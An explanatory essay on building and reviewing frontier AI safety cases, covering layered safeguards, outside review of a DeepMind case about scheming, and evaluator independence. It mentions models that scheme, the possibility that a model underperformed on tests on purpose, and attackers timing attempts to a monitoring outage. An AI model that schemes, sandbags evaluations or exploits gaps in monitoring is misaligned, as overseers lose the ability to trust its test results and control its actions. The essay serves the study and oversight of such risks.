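The claim at the top of the case should match the decision. Developers often state it as a yes-or-no claim, such as "deployment poses no unacceptable risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice it is often impossible to say this with certainty. A number with a confidence level is easier to check. For the three-barrier example, the claim could be that novices get the whole biological procedure in fewer than 100 of 10,000 sessions, with 95 percent confidence, for one named version of the product.

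The claims below it are one for each barrier, one about dependence between the barriers and one about the assembled system. The joint test and the red-team result in this table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Refusal training misses under 9.5% of sessions | 12 misses in 200 | Real novices word their requests differently |
| C2. The output classifier misses under 5.2% | 5 misses in 200 | The released model's answers differ from those in the test |
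| C3. Account monitoring misses under 25.2% | 40 misses in 200 | Monitoring sees only what the classifier flags |
| C4. All three miss the same session under 1% of the time | No joint misses in 300 shared cases | An encoding that nobody tested defeats all three |
| C5. Under 26% of novices who adapt would succeed within 100 hours | Ten testers each failed for 100 hours | The tested product had stricter settings than the released one |

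Safety engineers call a doubt about a claim in the safety case a defeater. Defeaters are easier to track if each is numbered after the claim it challenges, so that D4-1 is the first doubt about claim C4. The developer can answer a defeater with evidence or narrow the claim. If neither works, a named person has to accept the remaining risk.

C4 supports the top claim directly. If the reviewer rejects C4, the case has to rely on the best single barrier, whose figure of 5.2 percent is five times the limit. C1 to C3 show what protection would remain if a barrier failed, so the case needs them to claim defense in depth. C5 looks weak beside the others because ten testers can't support a stronger claim, and the reviewer should know that before deciding.

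### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer who gets a weak answer to either of the first two questions can send the case back without reading any test results.

| | Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which decision, harm, attacker and product version does the case cover? | "Severe harm" without a definition, or a system without a boundary |
| 2 | Which safeguards count as separate barriers, and what do they share? | A list of layers with no dependency table |
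| 3 | How often does each barrier miss on its own? | Percentages without case counts, or miss and false refusal rates from different settings |
| 4 | How often do all the barriers miss the same case? | A product of miss rates with no joint data |
| 5 | What can people who know the defenses do against the whole product? | One figure from a fixed list of old attacks |
| 6 | Which common causes did the developer create on purpose? | Thousands of cases from a single environment |
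| 7 | Which doubts remain, and who accepted them? | No doubts at all, or doubts that nobody owns |
| 8 | What would make the case expire? | A review date and nothing else |

A decision-maker may not understand a safety case even if its answers look good on paper. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety case may no longer prove that anyone understands the system, because companies decide under time pressure and AI tools can write documents that merely look coherent. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, use it to reason and make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand.

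In a simple prediction test, the executive could say how the joint miss rate would change if the output classifier stopped working, before looking up the answer. In the three-barrier example, it rises from 3 to 120 in 10,000, even if the other two barriers are independent. An executive who expects a small change isn't ready to approve the release. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised similar tests in a trial about a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet.

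### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how six outsiders tried to find flaws in a published safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

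DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests indicate Gemini lacks at least one of these. This is an inability argument, not a layered one, but it has a similar weakness. If a model could cause severe harm with only one of the two abilities, showing that it lacks the other would not rule out that harm.

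The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for dividing a case into claims, arguments and evidence and finding doubts that could change the conclusion. They first read the case separately so they wouldn't influence each other. Then they checked the logic, drew their own model of the system, traced routes to harm and weighed the test results. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

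Their best counterexample to the first step is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which required no stealth. A faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 after a bad software deployment, although that is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they count more against DeepMind's broad top-level claim, which covers severe harm of any kind, than against the narrower claim about scheming in the text.

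On the second step, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. The tests cover the language model itself, which is one of 11 components the reviewers identified in the system. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose.

Other gaps were more basic. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, and "internal deployment" could have meant one laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for a research paper, but they also praised it as unusually explicit and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

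Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers a structured safety case, the hazard analysis behind it, the conditions that would invalidate it, and their own view of its weakest parts. Reviewers should work out the routes to harm themselves before reading the developer's version. Both sides should then expect several rounds of challenge and reply. The case should name the company as its author rather than individual employees, because the company is responsible for the release and because personal criticism is uncomfortable to give and receive.

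Many of the concerns had already come up in the first unstructured reading. The team says that with closer contact, it could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing. Six people working full time could finish one four-person-month round in under three weeks, so the workload is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

### The York critique

In a March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York criticize how the whole field builds AI safety cases, rather than a single case as the DeepMind reviewers did. They object that these cases begin with a finished model, and they also make several complaints about structure.

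One problem is that some claims rest directly on evidence, with no argument linking the two. In one published example, evidence alone supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. C1 in the table above has the same problem until the developer explains why the 200 test sessions resemble what novices would do in practice.

Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals to split the work into separate documents, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development affect each other and splitting them up prevents a holistic review. In a layered case, the split could hide the fact that two barriers share training data.

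They also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because flexibility is the reason for having them. Buhl and colleagues, whose work they criticize elsewhere, also list flexibility as a benefit. Finally, they oppose reviewing a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this method. The DeepMind review is some evidence against them on this point, because its counter-cases serve a similar purpose and produced useful objections.

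They propose replacing current practice with a hazard log, which records each hazard and what the developer is doing about it, and a named risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They also present a worked argument about two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, that covers controls for each during development, at deployment and afterward.

These proposals would improve most AI safety cases, but they don't solve the problem of dependence between barriers. In a short example, Feakins and colleagues reduce the risk of harmful answers with human feedback training, then reduce the remaining risk with a second training method. Both methods change the same model's weights, and the example gives no reason to think that the second would prevent the harmful answers that the first doesn't.

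None of the researchers they criticize seems to have published a reply. Practice has moved partly toward the critics' position, since OpenAI now asks for safety documentation during training. Barrett and colleagues also conclude that tests of the product aren't enough without evidence about how the company manages changes, checks its test equipment and supervises its own decisions. A defender of the current approach could still point out that the York paper concedes that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may struggle with systems as unpredictable as these.

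### When a measurement expires

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for immediate successors of the tested models within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. They add that DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities that the models lack according to the case, because those abilities make products more useful. A safety case should therefore set a time limit and also require a retest after any of four kinds of change.

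| Change | What expires | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Refusal results, scores of barriers that read the model's answers or internal activity, joint and end-to-end results | All barriers on the shared cases with the new model's answers, then a new adaptive attack on the whole product |
| Retrained classifier or new threshold | Its miss and false refusal rates, and every joint rate that includes it | The classifier on the stored cases and on new ones, then a new joint count and a short adaptive attack |
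| New attack | The claim that the test cases resemble real attempts | Many variations of the attack, against each barrier and against the whole stack |
| Barrier out of service | Joint and end-to-end results, for as long as the outage lasts | A new joint count without that barrier, then planted cases once it is back |

Retraining one classifier is the change that takes the least work to check. If the other barriers and the texts they read haven't changed, their verdicts on the stored cases remain valid, so the tester needs to run only the new classifier on those cases. The tester also needs new cases, because the team may have trained the classifier on cases the old version missed. Similarly, a patch for a new attack may block the published wording but not slight variations.

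The developer can prepare for outages. If the output classifier is off for 1 percent of the year, or nearly four days, the average joint miss rate in the example rises from 3 to about 4 in 10,000, assuming independence. This average understates the risk because an attacker who notices the outage can make every attempt during those days, when the rate is 120 in 10,000. The safety case should state how long the product may run without each barrier before the company restricts access.

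The developer can review the safety case and keep it current only if it knows which version is running. The DeepMind reviewers warn that evidence for one version guarantees nothing about the next unless the developer controls changes and repeats tests.

Reviews go out of date too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assesses models from July 15. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Almost four months is a long delay in checking whether models have crossed such a threshold.

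### Near misses as running evidence

Between retests, real use provides evidence, including near misses, which are attempts that only the last barrier stopped. Barrett and colleagues want developers to collect these incidents and use them to update the hazard log and the estimate of residual risk.

Suppose the three barriers act in order, and the log shows these stops in two months.

| | Refusal training | Output classifier | Account monitoring only |
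|---|---|---|---|
| May | 1,900 | 90 | 10 |
| June | 1,900 | 60 | 40 |

The company stopped 2,000 attempts in both May and June and knows of no harm. But of the 100 detected attempts that reached the classifier each month, it missed 10 in May and 40 in June. Either the classifier got worse or attackers found something that beats it, and the company should be able to tell which from the 40 logged attempts. The share missed is more informative than the number of near misses, which would also rise if more people were attacking.

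Near misses also suggest how much harm is getting through. If monitoring misses 20 percent of what reaches it, about one attempt succeeds for every four it stops. The ten near misses in May would then imply two or three successes, and the 40 in June about ten. If monitoring is more likely to miss the attempts that also beat the classifier, the true numbers are higher.

The log can't show the joint miss rate, because it leaves out every attempt that all the barriers missed. Biologists use a formula to estimate animal populations from repeated trappings, and the same formula can estimate the number of missed attempts, but it assumes that the barriers catch attempts independently. In the earlier test of two classifiers on 1,000 cases, one classifier alone caught 30 cases, the other alone caught 70, and both caught 870. The formula gives an estimate of 30 × 70 / 870, or about two cases that got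 past both classifiers, when the actual number was 30.

A log provides little evidence about the last barrier, because no later barrier catches its mistakes. The developer has to test that barrier with planted cases, and should also run the later barriers on a sample of requests that earlier ones blocked, so that the log contains some evidence on every barrier.

### Access and independence

In October 2026, Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would create meaningful oversight. The answer depends a good deal on what reviewers can see, what they can publish and who pays them.

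Reviewers' access varies widely, even at one company. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. A review like that can find gaps in the reasoning but can't independently check the data. Reviewers of an earlier report also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks.

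Access of this kind matters for layered cases because some weaknesses lie outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of monitors that don't cover all of a company's deployments, which a test of the finished model can't reveal. A reviewer of a layered case also needs to switch barriers off, add secret test cases and read the raw verdicts. Many outside testers have much less access than this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some get days instead of weeks, and that testers often share one connection with a usage cap. Running a few thousand shared cases through several barriers could easily exceed that cap.

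Better access has so far come with limits on publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are relying on METR's judgment, but they can't check it. For a layered safety case, an upper limit on the joint miss rate and the number of cases it is based on should be easier to publish, since they reveal little about how the barriers work.

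Financial ties are the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but it makes money by helping other organizations adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's reputation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they report.

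Developers can often choose their reviewers as well. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A reviewer who needs the developer's consent has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if nobody threatens to withdraw that consent.

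Even with full access, independent reviewers need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. C4 in the table above is specific enough to test, because one joint miss in the 300 cases would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent and defeat the claim.

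A reviewer who can't get the joint data still has to decide, and the defensible course is to credit only the best of the barriers whose tests they trust. In the example, that means rejecting the case. The developer can then run the barriers on the same cases and resubmit, or restrict the product to people for whom a miss rate of 5.2 percent is acceptable.
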